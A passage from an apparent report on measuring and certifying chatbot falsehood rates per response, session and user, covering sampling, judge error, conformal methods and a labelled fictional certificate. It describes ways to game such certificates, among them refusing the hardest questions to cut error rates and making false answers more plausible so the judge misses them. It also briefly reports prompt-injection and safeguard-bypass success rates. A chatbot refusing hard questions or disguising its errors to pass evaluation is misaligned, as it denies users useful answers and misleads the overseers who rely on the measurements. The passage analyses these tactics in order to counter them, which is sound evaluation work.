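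It does something similar for *prompt injection*, in which a third party uses text to try to take control of the model. With 15 attempts per scenario, at least one attack succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases with Astra and 27.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures have the same form as a session exposure share, with attempts in place of turns.

### How many sessions to sample

Suppose a certifier draws 500 sessions of ten responses each from a log. The judge reads 5,000 responses, but these carry less information about the per-response rate than 5,000 unrelated ones would, because errors cluster within sessions. The *design effect* measures the loss:

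1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of responses in each session and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same session. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so a sample of 5,000 responses gives the same precision as 5,000 / 1.9, or about 2,630, independent responses. If the per-response rate is 1%, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 0.38 percentage points, compared with 0.28 for 5,000 independent responses.

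The formula assumes that the certifier chose the sessions at random, that they are independent of one another, and that they all have the same length and the same correlation between any two responses within a session. Unequal lengths make the loss worse, and a standard adjustment for this replaces m with the average squared length divided by the average length. In the earlier population of 1,000 sessions, where most had one turn and a few had 40, the average length is 4.6 turns but the adjusted m is 20.6. This gives a design effect of 3.0, compared with 1.4 from the unadjusted formula.

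For the session exposure share, each session gives one yes-or-no result, so the sample size is 500. At the 6.8% share from the clustering model, the margin of error would be about 2.2 percentage points. The results are correlated again if the same people supply several sessions. If the 500 sessions came from 100 users with five each, and the correlation between one user's sessions was 0.2, they would give only as much precision as about 280 independent sessions.

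A certifier with a budget for 5,000 judgements could read one response from each of 5,000 unrelated sessions. This would give the best estimate of the per-response rate but almost no information about the session exposure share, so the certifier has to choose the measure before designing the sample.

If a certifier picks responses at random and reads the whole session each came from, long sessions will be overrepresented, because they contain more responses to pick. In the population of 1,000 sessions, with a 1% error rate per response, 4.2% of sessions contained a falsehood. Picking by response would give an estimate of 17.5%, unless the certifier weighted each session by 1 divided by its length.

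The opposite mistake is to pick sessions at random, read only the last response in each, and call the result a rate per turn. One-turn sessions would then supply 60% of the responses, although they contain only 13% of the turns. Williams and colleagues sampled user turns uniformly, which suits a rate per turn. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI describes sampling conversations uniformly and regenerating the final turn. Taken literally, this gives a rate for final turns, which could differ from the rate for all turns if errors become more or less common during a conversation.

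#### When the sample contains no failures

A certifier might want to claim that fewer than 1% of sessions contain a consequential falsehood. If the true share were exactly 1%, the chance that n sampled sessions contained no such falsehood would be 0.99^n. This first drops below 5% at n = 299, so 299 clean sessions support the claim "under 1%" at 95% confidence. The certifier needs 473 sessions if one of them contains a consequential falsehood, and 628 if two do.

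The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- The sessions are independent, random draws from the population that the certificate describes.
- The certifier fixed the number of sessions in advance and did not stop at a convenient moment.
- The system and its use stay the same afterwards.
- The judge misses nothing.

The last assumption is the least realistic. If the judge catches only 80% of the sessions that contain a falsehood, the certifier needs 373 sessions without a flag.

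Good systems can also fail this test. If the true share is 0.5%, half the permitted level, the chance of 299 clean sessions is 22%. At a true share of 0.1%, it is 74%. A certifier who doesn't want to reject good systems should therefore draw a larger sample and allow some failures.

Rare failures require far more sessions. Supporting a claim of "under 1 in 100,000" takes about 300,000 sessions without a failure. One way to reduce the number is to sample from an altered model that fails more often and then correct for the difference, as in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). Suppose a particular false answer has a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the real model and 1 in 100 under the altered model. Each time it appears in the altered model's output, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The paper's experiments used single questions. According to the paper,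 extending the method to several turns requires a model of how the user responds to each answer.

### How judge error accumulates

A small error rate in the judge becomes a large one over a session. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of true responses. In a ten-turn session with no falsehoods, it has ten chances to make that mistake, so it flags 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, of clean sessions. At 30 turns the figure is 26%. A perfect chatbot would appear to have a session exposure share of 9.6%. (This assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If they cluster on certain subjects, it flags fewer clean sessions.)

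Current judges may be much less accurate than this. The judge in HalluHard agreed with human annotators on 88% of its decisions. A judge that wrongly flagged 12% of true responses would flag 72% of ten-turn sessions that contained no falsehoods.

If the certifier knows how often the judge is wrong, the observed share can be corrected. *Sensitivity* is the share of exposed sessions that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of clean sessions that it leaves unflagged. The corrected share is

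(observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge catches 80% of false responses and wrongly flags 1% of true ones. For ten-turn sessions, the session-level specificity is 90.4%. If each exposed session has one false response, the session-level sensitivity is about 82% rather than 80%, because the judge sometimes misses the false response but wrongly flags a true one. If the judge flags 15% of sessions, the corrected share of exposed sessions is 0.054 / 0.722, or 7.5%.

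This correction is sensitive to small errors in the judge's estimated false-flag rate. If the judge actually flags 1.5% of true responses, the same observed 15% corresponds to a share of only 1.4%. To tell these cases apart, the certifier needs a large set of responses whose truth is already known. If the judge wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 true responses, its false-flag rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%, a range too wide to distinguish a share of 7.5% from one of 1.4%.

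It is usually better to have people check the judge's verdicts on the sample itself. Suppose the judge flags 150 of 1,000 sessions, and expert reviewers confirm 62 of them. The reviewers also read 200 of the 850 unflagged sessions, chosen at random, and find falsehoods in 3. That implies about 13 exposed sessions among the 850, which, added to the 62, makes 75, or 7.5% of the sample. This estimate no longer depends on the judge's assumed error rates, but it is imprecise. Because the reviewers found only 3 missed sessions, the true number among the 850 could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 37.

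A judge could instead read the whole session and give one verdict. This stops false flags from accumulating across turns, but a judge reading 40 turns may overlook a single wrong sentence. The certifier would therefore have to measure sensitivity separately for long sessions.

#### Checking only some of the claims

Evaluators often save money by checking only a few claims from each response; HalluHard checked five. If they choose the claims at random, the estimated share of false claims is right on average, but the estimated session exposure share is too low.

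The tenant's ten responses contained eight claims each, and one of the 80 claims was false. A judge who checks five claims per response has a 5 in 8 chance of checking the false one. If 8% of sessions were exposed and all of them were like hers, the judge would report that 5% of sessions were exposed. Checking one claim per response would give 1%.

Dividing 5% by 62.5% gives the correct rate only if every exposed session has exactly one false claim. If a session has two false claims in different responses, the judge has an 86% chance of finding at least one, so the correction depends on how many falsehoods exposed sessions contain. The certifier has to check every claim in at least some sessions to find out. It takes less work to have the judge first pick out the consequential claims and then check all of those, since only those count toward the measure.

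### Linking one person's sessions

To estimate the user exposure share, a certifier has to sample users at random and read everything each of them received during the period. A random sample of sessions can miss the falsehoods a user received. If one of a user's ten sessions contained a falsehood and the sample includes only one of the ten, there is a 90% chance that she will appear unexposed.

Judging every response from a sample of 1,000 people would take 50,000 judgements, since the average person in the earlier population of 100 users received 50 responses a month. It would also give the judge more chances to be wrong. Among users who saw no falsehood, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of true responses would flag 9.6% of light users and 98% of heavy users, who receive 410 responses each. To wrongly flag fewer than 1% of users who received 50 responses, all of them true, the judge could wrongly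 flag no more than about 1 true response in 5,000.

Privacy measures often remove the link between a person's sessions. Williams and colleagues had software strip account identifiers and identifying details from the ChatGPT conversations before using them. This is sensible, but it prevents anyone from grouping the conversations by user. A developer could instead replace each account name with a random code and keep the key, so the certifier would see which sessions belong together but not whose they are. However, a month of someone's conversations can reveal who they are even without a name. It would be safer for the developer to run the certifier's judge on its own servers and release only the totals, with an auditor checking that it ran the judge correctly.

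Removing personal details can also confuse the judge. OpenAI suspected that its de-identification software had caused false positives for fabricated facts in tests of GPT-5.5. For example, if the software deleted a date from the tenant's message and the chatbot's answer repeated that date, the judge might think the chatbot had invented it.

The logs also exclude many people, because Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, requests sent by other companies' software and conversations with attached files. They would have left out the tenant's session if she had uploaded her lease, even though questions like hers can lead to costly mistakes.

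If 30% of users opt out and 20% of the rest saw a falsehood, the share of all users who saw one could be anywhere from 14% to 44%. The extremes are unlikely, but people who opt out may well ask more sensitive questions. A certificate should either describe its population as users who share their data or give the wider range. Adjusting for known differences, such as country or frequency of use, would help only if those differences explain why exposure differs between users who opt out and those who don't.

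The exposure rate per account can also differ from the rate per person. Suppose everyone has a work account and a personal account, and each account has a 10% chance of exposure in a month. If the two chances are independent, 10% of accounts are exposed but 19% of people are. When a family shares one account, the account rate can instead be higher than the rate per person, because a wrong homework answer given to one child makes the whole account count as exposed.

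A recruited panel avoids several of these difficulties. The certifier could pay a few thousand people to share all their chatbot conversations for a month, including those on second accounts, much as Guess and colleagues did with web browsing. Panel members may be less concerned about privacy than other users, and they may ask different questions when they know someone will read them. But a panel is probably the only way for an outsider to estimate how many people, rather than accounts, encountered a falsehood.

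### Statistical certificates for whole conversations

*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) estimates and certifies the probability that at least one response in a conversation would help with a harmful goal, such as making a toxin. This probability has the same form as a session exposure share, but it is for dangerous content instead of falsehoods.

For each of 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, they had language models write a pool of related questions and kept 100. They linked questions with similar meanings and defined several methods of moving through the pool at random. In one, the questions followed a path of links. In another, the next question was closer to the goal if the model had answered the last one and further away if it had refused. They drew 50 conversations for each goal and method, had GPT-4o judge the responses, and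 calculated a 95% confidence interval.

DeepSeek-R1's median interval for cybercrime was 72% to 94% when questions were drawn at random and occasionally included added text meant to defeat the model's safeguards. The lowest median interval in the study, for Amazon's Nova Premier, was 0% to 7.1%. Fifty conversations without a failure produce that same interval, so no model, however safe, could have earned a certificate for "under 5%". With this type of interval, which allows for error in both directions, a certifier would need 368 conversations without a failure to bring the upper limit below 1%.

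The guarantee covers new conversations drawn in the same way from the same pool of questions, as judged by GPT-4o. It doesn't cover real users, and the interval doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. *BEAVER* (2025) uses the same type of interval for single prompts, with 300 per task, and its guarantee also covers only the set of prompts it sampled from.

To adapt the approach to falsehoods, a certifier would replace the judge and the pool of questions. The hard part is making the pool resemble the questions tenants or patients actually ask. Otherwise, the estimates could be rigorous for the pool but not apply to real users.

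A different approach starts from a guarantee for a single turn. If the chance of a safe response is at least p whatever has happened in the conversation so far, the chance that k turns are all safe is at least p^k. This holds without assuming independence, because p is already the worst case. But the guarantee weakens quickly, and with p = 99% it is only 37% for a hundred turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tightens it by grouping the states of a conversation and bounding the risk within each group and in moving between them. In tests on six models, measured safety was higher than the certified level, as expected of a lower bound. These bounds also concern safety, and a bound of this kind for falsehoods would probably be too weak to use. Some questions are too hard for any system, so the worst case over all possible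 conversations would be very bad.

### Conformal guarantees for factuality

*Conformal* methods don't measure a system's falsehood rate. They filter its answers until a chosen share of them contain no false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto introduced the version for language models, known as *conformal factuality*, in 2024. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) sets out the procedure, which works like this for a target of 90%:

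1. Collect 99 answers to questions with known correct answers, and split each answer into separate claims.
2. Have a model score every claim for how likely it is to be true.
3. For each answer, record the highest score that any false claim received.
4. Sort these 99 numbers and take the 90th from the bottom as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.8.
5. In new answers, delete every claim that doesn't score above 0.8.

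A false claim survives only if it scores above the threshold. This happened in at most 9 of the 99 test answers, so it should happen in about one new answer in ten. By the general result in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026), the chance that no false claim survives in a new answer is between 90% and 91% in this example. The guarantee requires the new question and the test questions to be *exchangeable*, which roughly means that they come from the same source and that their order carries no information.

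The guarantee holds no matter how bad the scores are, but bad scores make the filter delete more. If false claims often score highly, the threshold rises and the filter removes most true claims too. An empty answer satisfies the guarantee, so a certificate based on the guarantee should also state how much of each answer the filter keeps.

The 90% guarantee is also an average over questions, or *marginal*, as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) points out. If nine questions in ten are easy and one is legal, filtered answers could be free of false claims 95% of the time on the easy questions and 45% of the time on the legal ones, and the guarantee would still hold.

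These methods set guarantees per response. If up to 10% of filtered responses contain a false claim, a ten-turn session has no useful guarantee, because the bound on its chance of containing one is 10 × 10%, or 100%. To guarantee that at most 10% of ten-turn sessions contain a false claim, the certifier would need a target of 99% of responses with no false claims. With 99 test answers, the threshold would then be the highest score that any false claim received, and the filter could delete nearly everything.

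The certifier could instead treat each session as the unit and record the highest score of any false claim in each of 99 sessions. The calculation is the same, but exchangeability is harder to justify. Filtering changes what the user reads and what she asks next, so sessions with the filter on differ from the unfiltered sessions used to set the threshold. The certifier would have to collect new sessions with the filter on and check that the promised rate still held, which means estimating the session exposure share directly.

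A related problem arises in reasoning within a single answer, where deleting a false step can leave later steps without support. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a stricter standard, *coherent factuality*, under which the remaining steps must still follow from one another. This standard assumes that someone knows which steps depend on which, but according to the paper, that information may not be available in practice. Claims in a conversation also depend on one another, as the tenant's moving date depends on her notice period, but they may be several turns apart.

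Some conformal guarantees have little to do with how often users see falsehoods. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) guarantees that, with high probability, a set of sampled answers contains at least one correct answer. If the chatbot gave the tenant five different notice periods, one of them right, it would meet that guarantee while showing her four falsehoods.

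## Gaming, and the choice of measure for a certificate

A developer can earn a certificate by making its system more truthful, or by changing how people use the system so that the same falsehoods produce a better number. Suppose 1,000 people each have one 20-turn session with a chatbot in a month. Each response has a 1% chance of containing a consequential falsehood, and the errors are independent. Here are four changes that make no answer more accurate:

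| Change | False responses | Per-response rate | Sessions exposed | Users exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 1.0% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Cut each session into two of 10 turns | 200 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| Add 20 trivial replies to each session | 200 | 0.5% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Send a welcome message to 1,000 people who never ask anything | 200 | 0.95% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Decline half of all questions, chosen at random | 100 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

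None of the three rates withstands all four changes, so each change needs its own counter-measure.

### Splitting sessions

Splitting each session in two reduces the session exposure share from 18.2% to 9.6%, although users receive the same 200 false responses. The number of exposed sessions rises slightly, from 182 to 191, but the total number of sessions doubles.

Companies sometimes shorten sessions for good reasons. In 2023 Microsoft limited its new Bing chatbot to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, and cleared the context after each session. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explains that very long chats could confuse the model and that most users found their answers within five turns. At an error rate of 1% per response, this cap would bring the session exposure share down to 4.9%. But if the cap also made the model less confused, the error rate per response would have fallen too,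 and Microsoft would have deserved credit for that part of the improvement.

The certifier can counter this by counting over a fixed number of responses. It puts each user's responses in order, whichever session they came from, and groups them into blocks of 20. In the example, the share of blocks containing a falsehood is 18.2% both before and after the split. This method requires linking each user's sessions and leaves out anyone who received fewer than 20 responses, so the certifier should also publish a figure for shorter blocks. Before release, when there are no real sessions to link, the certifier can use standard conversations of a fixed length instead.

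### Padding and refusing

A developer can lower a chatbot's per-response rate of falsehoods by having it ask "Shall I go on?" before each answer, since each of these questions counts as a response with nothing false in it. A developer can also lower the rate by attracting easier questions. Suppose a chatbot is wrong in 4% of its answers about law and 0.5% of the rest. If a quarter of its questions are legal, its per-response rate is 1.4%. If an advertising campaign about recipes reduces the legal questions to a tenth of the total, the rate drops to 0.85%.

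A certifier can stop easy or empty traffic from lowering a chatbot's falsehood rate by fixing the mix of tasks. It decides in advance which kinds of question count and how much weight each gets, so a rate of 1.4% stays at 1.4% however many people ask about recipes. Requests to "go on" get no weight, and neither do people who only received a welcome message. Because the weighted rate doesn't describe the chatbot's real traffic, the certifier should publish the unweighted rate too.

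Refusals are harder to judge. Dividing errors by answers given, rather than by all responses, removes the benefit of refusing at random, but a system can still lower its error rate by refusing its hardest questions. If the half it declines would have produced 90% of the errors, it gives 10,000 answers with 20 errors, a rate of 0.2%. Some of these refusals are good behaviour, because the tenant is better off hearing that the chatbot can't interpret her lease than hearing the wrong notice period. But a chatbot that answers only half of its questions isn't much use to her.

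The certificate should therefore pair the falsehood rate with the share of questions that received a correct and usable answer. In this example that share falls from 99% to about 50%, assuming every answer without a falsehood was usable. A reply such as "Notice periods vary, so check your lease" should count as no answer if the tenant has already uploaded the lease.

### Favouring some users over others

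The per-response rate and the user exposure share give developers reasons to reduce errors for different users. If everyone in the earlier population of 90 light users and ten heavy users has an error rate of 1%, the user exposure share is 18%. Halving the error rate for light users lowers that share to 14%, but lowers the per-response rate only to 0.91%. Halving it for heavy users lowers the per-response rate to 0.59%, but 17% of users are still exposed. Most heavy users will encounter a falsehood within the month either way, so a developer judged on the user exposure share has little reason to help them.

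If a certificate reports only the share of users who encounter a falsehood in a given month, it gives the developer no reason to prevent further falsehoods for users who have already encountered one. The developer could move those users to a cheaper and less accurate model until the end of the month without affecting the share. This is a little far-fetched, because the developer would need to detect its own falsehoods, but the certificate can remove the incentive by giving the number of falsehoods per user as well. It should also break the results down by level of use.

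A developer might also submit data from a quiet month, or give visitors a new guest identity each time they return. The certifier can prevent the first by fixing the calendar period in advance. To counter the second, it must link the identities or recruit a panel of users.

### False beliefs carried over in memory

Many chatbots save notes about a user and consult them in later sessions. Suppose the chatbot gives the tenant the wrong notice period on Monday and saves "notice period: one month". On Thursday, in a new session, she asks when to send her letter, and the chatbot works out a date from the saved note. A judge who sees only Thursday's session and the note could easily assume that she supplied the period herself and blame her for the mistake. The certificate would then count only one of the two consequential falsehoods the chatbot gave her.

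In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how such errors last. They built 144 simulated interactions of 15 turns each and planted a false answer at the third turn. In different versions of each interaction, they put the error in the system's memory, in the answer that shaped the user's next question, in both, or in neither. They compared how often the error turned up later.

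When the error was in both the dialogue and the memory, it appeared in the next response about 60 percentage points more often than in the clean version. After twelve turns the difference was 4 to 7 points. The error lasted longer in the memory itself, and a direct question could still bring it out after it had disappeared from ordinary answers. Xiao and colleagues also tested repairing the interaction shortly after the error. Correcting the dialogue removed 28% of the remaining effect, correcting the memory removed 70%, and correcting both removed 98%.

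This is decent evidence that clearing a chat does not remove an error, but the answering models were small and a language model simulated the user. Xiao and colleagues also kept only cases where the false answer had entered the memory, so the results don't show how often that happens. Errors faded from a memory that the system continually rewrote, but persisted in one that stored each exchange separately.

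To close this loophole, the certifier should show the judge each memory entry with its source, and count any consequential falsehood that is based on an entry the system got wrong. It could also test the memory directly. *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for errors in AI memory, separately checks what a system extracts from conversations, how it updates its memory and how it answers questions from it.

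### Errors that the judge misses

A developer can also improve every rate by making falsehoods harder to detect. *Truthfulness standards and credibility*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that a standard nominally requires truth but in practice requires credibility to the certifier. It calls this a textbook case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people make it a target.

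Suppose 1% of responses are false and the judge catches 80% of them, giving a measured rate of 0.8%. If training makes the false answers more plausible and the judge now catches only 40%, the measured rate halves while the true rate stays at 1%. The same problem arises whether the certifier counts falsehoods by response, session or user, so it has to keep its judge away from developers, replace the judge from time to time, and have experts check a random sample of the responses the judge passed.

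### HealthBench's correction for length

OpenAI already corrects HealthBench scores for answer length, which a developer could easily exploit. HealthBench tests models on health conversations, and a grading model awards points against criteria that doctors wrote. A longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria, so a model can raise its score by writing more. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged and subtracts 2.99 points out of 100 for each additional 500 characters. On HealthBench Professional, a version based on clinicians' work, it subtracts 1.47 points. Shorter answers gain points at the same rate.

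The adjustment can reverse a ranking, as the HealthBench results for two earlier models show:

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in characters | 2,313 | 1,764 |
| Unadjusted score | 58.4 | 55.6 |
| Adjustment | −1.9 | +1.4 |
| Adjusted score | 56.5 | 57.0 |

OpenAI publishes the adjusted score, the unadjusted score and the length together. This is a good example for a certificate to follow because readers can undo a correction they disagree with. Other developers can apply the formula too. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) uses it for a medical model whose answers on HealthBench Professional averaged about 4,400 characters, and the correction lowers the model's score by about seven points.

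Still, developers can tune a product to the length penalty. OpenAI does not mention the penalty in its models' prompts, but in *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) gave their medical system a 3,000-character limit and told it to cut verbosity without cutting content. Its average answer on HealthBench Professional shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and its score rose from 61.7 to 62.7.

Under the published formula, that cut adds 4.7 points. If both scores include the adjustment, as the paper implies, the unadjusted score must have fallen by about 3.6 points, so the shorter answers had lost something that the grader rewarded, though a busy doctor might still prefer them. The adjusted score doesn't distinguish points gained through brevity from those gained through better medical advice.

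The formula can reward a model for not answering. A model that left every answer blank and earned no points would still score 5.9 on HealthBench Professional, and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard, where the penalty is steeper. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) addresses a related problem by giving zero to any response with a safety-critical error, however short it is. A truthfulness certificate needs the same rule so that brevity never offsets a consequential falsehood.

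A longer answer tends to earn more points on HealthBench, but it also has more chances to contain a false claim. Correcting a falsehood rate for length would excuse some errors in long answers, and developers could then pad answers with safe sentences to get more errors excused. It seems better to publish the average length next to an uncorrected rate. The HealthBench formula also doesn't account for the number of turns, so it doesn't protect against splitting sessions.

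### Responses or people

The per-response rate has several advantages. A certifier can estimate it by judging single responses from unrelated conversations, without learning who received them, and can compare two products on the same questions even if their customers differ. Unlike the exposure shares, it doesn't rise just because people use a product for longer, and it includes false responses after the first.

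Facebook (2019) gives another reason why Meta counts views of harmful content. A few posts can get most of the views, so a count of posts would be misleading. Usually only one person reads a chatbot's response, so the per-response rate is the closest equivalent to a rate per view.

A per-response rate is only partly independent of how people chat, though. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that their system scored about 6 points higher on HealthBench Professional when it received the whole conversation rather than only the user's last message, even though only 115 of the 525 conversations had more than one user message. A per-response rate can depend just as much on what came before the response, so a certifier who wants to compare products has to give each one the same conversation history as well as the same question.

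The argument for session and user rates is that people use a chatbot for whole tasks and over months, so a rate per response makes their risk look tiny. Critics of Meta make the same complaint about its rates per view. Andre Oboler, chief executive of the Online Hate Prevention Institute, likened Meta's approach to "measuring Mount Everest in light-years and then saying it looks very small". According to the institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?*, Facebook cut its removals of hate speech by 79% with little or no effect on the reported prevalence.

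The drop in removals is weaker evidence than the institute suggests. As it acknowledges, hardly anyone might have seen the removed posts anyway, in which case prevalence should barely change. But Oboler's complaint about the unit is fair. A reader who learns that 0.5% of responses are false will probably not work out that someone who receives 50 responses a month has a 22% chance of getting at least one false one.

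The 22% depends as much on the user as on the system. Defenders of the per-response rate can raise this as an objection, but it doesn't make the number less relevant to the user.

Surveys are one way to learn what people experience. *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, by CCDH, an advocacy group that campaigns against online hate, describes an internal 2021 survey in which Meta asked almost 240,000 Instagram users whether they had encountered any of 22 kinds of harm in the previous seven days. The result is a user exposure share for a seven-day period. Surveys suit unwanted sexual advances much better than falsehoods, because people cannot report a falsehood they believe, as with the tenant who believes a wrong notice period.

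A certifier can calculate both the per-response rate and the session exposure share from the same verdicts if it samples whole sessions and judges every response in them. It then has to read more responses to reach the same precision.

### Which measure for which decision

| Decision | Main measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing models | Per-response rate and session exposure share on the same fixed-length conversations | Every model faces the same questions for the same number of turns |
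| Informing the public | User exposure share over a month, by level of use | People want to know how likely they are to encounter a falsehood that matters |
| Setting a regulatory limit | Per-response rate in each high-stakes subject, with a fixed mix of tasks | The developer can control it, and every false response counts |
| Finding faults | First-error chance by turn, falsehoods per session and turns until correction | Engineers need to know where errors begin and how long they last |

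The choice of measure for regulators is the most debatable. Limiting the share of users exposed to falsehoods would penalise popularity, since a chatbot could break the law because its users had started asking more questions. Limiting the share of sessions exposed would encourage developers to shorten sessions. A regulator who cares about whole sessions can still choose an acceptable share of exposed sessions and calculate a per-response limit that guarantees it for sessions of a given length.

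A system could pass a per-response limit while doing badly late in long conversations, if most of its responses came early in short ones. The regulator could therefore investigate any system whose falsehood rate in blocks of 20 responses is unusually high.

Deliberately difficult questions and chats that users flagged are more useful than ordinary traffic for finding faults, but their error rates don't belong on a certificate.

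### Why a threshold belongs to one unit

"Less than 1%" means very different things depending on whether it counts responses, sessions or users. If errors are independent, a system that is wrong in 1% of responses makes at least one error in 1% of one-turn sessions and 9.6% of ten-turn sessions, and 98% of users who receive 400 responses get at least one wrong response.

A certifier can't use a standard factor to convert error rates per response into error rates per session, because systems differ in how their errors cluster. Suppose two chatbots both have ten-turn sessions. Chatbot A is wrong in 1% of responses, but its errors cluster (with a correlation of 0.3 in the beta-binomial model), so only 4.2% of its sessions contain at least one wrong response. Chatbot B is wrong in 0.7% of responses, but its errors are independent, so 6.8% of its sessions contain at least one. Only B would pass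 a limit of 0.8% of responses, and only A would pass a limit of 5% of sessions.

Published data may not be precise enough to convert a rate per message into a rate per user, even for one system and one kind of event. In OpenAI's 2025 figures, the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania was seven times the share of messages with such signs. But OpenAI rounded the share of messages to 0.01%, so the true ratio could be from about 4 to 15. A regulator who wants limits in two units therefore has to measure and justify each one separately.

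### A specimen certificate

The following statement is an illustration. The scheme does not exist, the product is fictional and all the figures are invented.

> **Specimen certificate for ExampleChat 4.2**
>
> *Population.* This certificate covers sessions in English that adults in the United Kingdom held with the public version, with web search and memory switched on. It excludes users who did not agree to share their conversations.
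>
> *Unit.* A session is a series of turns in one thread with no pause longer than one hour.
>
> *Event.* A session counts if the system displayed at least one consequential falsehood, including any that came from its own memory of earlier sessions.
>
> *Period.* The sessions began from 1 April to 30 June 2026.
>
> *Corrections.* A session counts even if the system corrected the falsehood in a later response, but not if it did so within the same response.
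>
> *Result and confidence.* Experts read 2,000 randomly chosen sessions in full, each from a different user, and found that 60 counted, which gives an estimate of 3.0%. With 95% confidence, the share is below 4%.
>
> *Companion figures.*
> - Sessions that ended with a falsehood uncorrected: 2.5%
> - Blocks of ten consecutive responses to one user that contained a falsehood: 7%
> - Per-response falsehood rate, using the certifier's standard mix of tasks: 0.9%
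> - Users who encountered at least one falsehood in April: 24%; three or more: 5%
> - Session exposure share for legal questions, the worst of six subjects: 7%
> - Questions that received a correct and usable answer: 88%
>
> *Expiry.* This certificate expires on 30 June 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model, the memory or the limits on session length.

The population clause names the settings because they affect accuracy. It excludes users who did not share their conversations, since the certifier has no evidence about them. The unit clause uses the one-hour rule, which an auditor can reproduce.

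Under the event clause, exposure begins when a falsehood is "displayed", and the mention of memory covers falsehoods like the one in the tenant's Thursday session. The certifier would have chosen the period clause's dates before April began, so the developer could not later pick a quarter with good results.

The corrections clause applies the "ever exposed" rule, and the companion figure of 2.5% gives the share left uncorrected.

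The 95% in the result clause means that an upper limit calculated this way will be at or above the true share in at least 95% of random samples. This allows for chance in which sessions the certifier drew, but not for mistakes by the experts or disagreement about which falsehoods are consequential, so the full report behind the certificate would have to give the rate at which two experts reached the same verdict. The limit of 4% is also only an example, and a certifier would need to justify it for the product's intended use.

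Most of the companion figures help prevent or detect a specific kind of gaming. The rate in blocks of ten responses would reveal session-splitting, the standard mix of tasks removes the benefit of padding, and the share of usable answers shows whether a system refuses too much. Reporting the figure for three or more falsehoods protects users who have already encountered one. The tenant can see from the figure for legal questions that her risk is more than twice the average.

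The expiry clause covers changes to session limits as well as to the model, because a new cap of five turns per session could improve the headline figure without making any answer more accurate.
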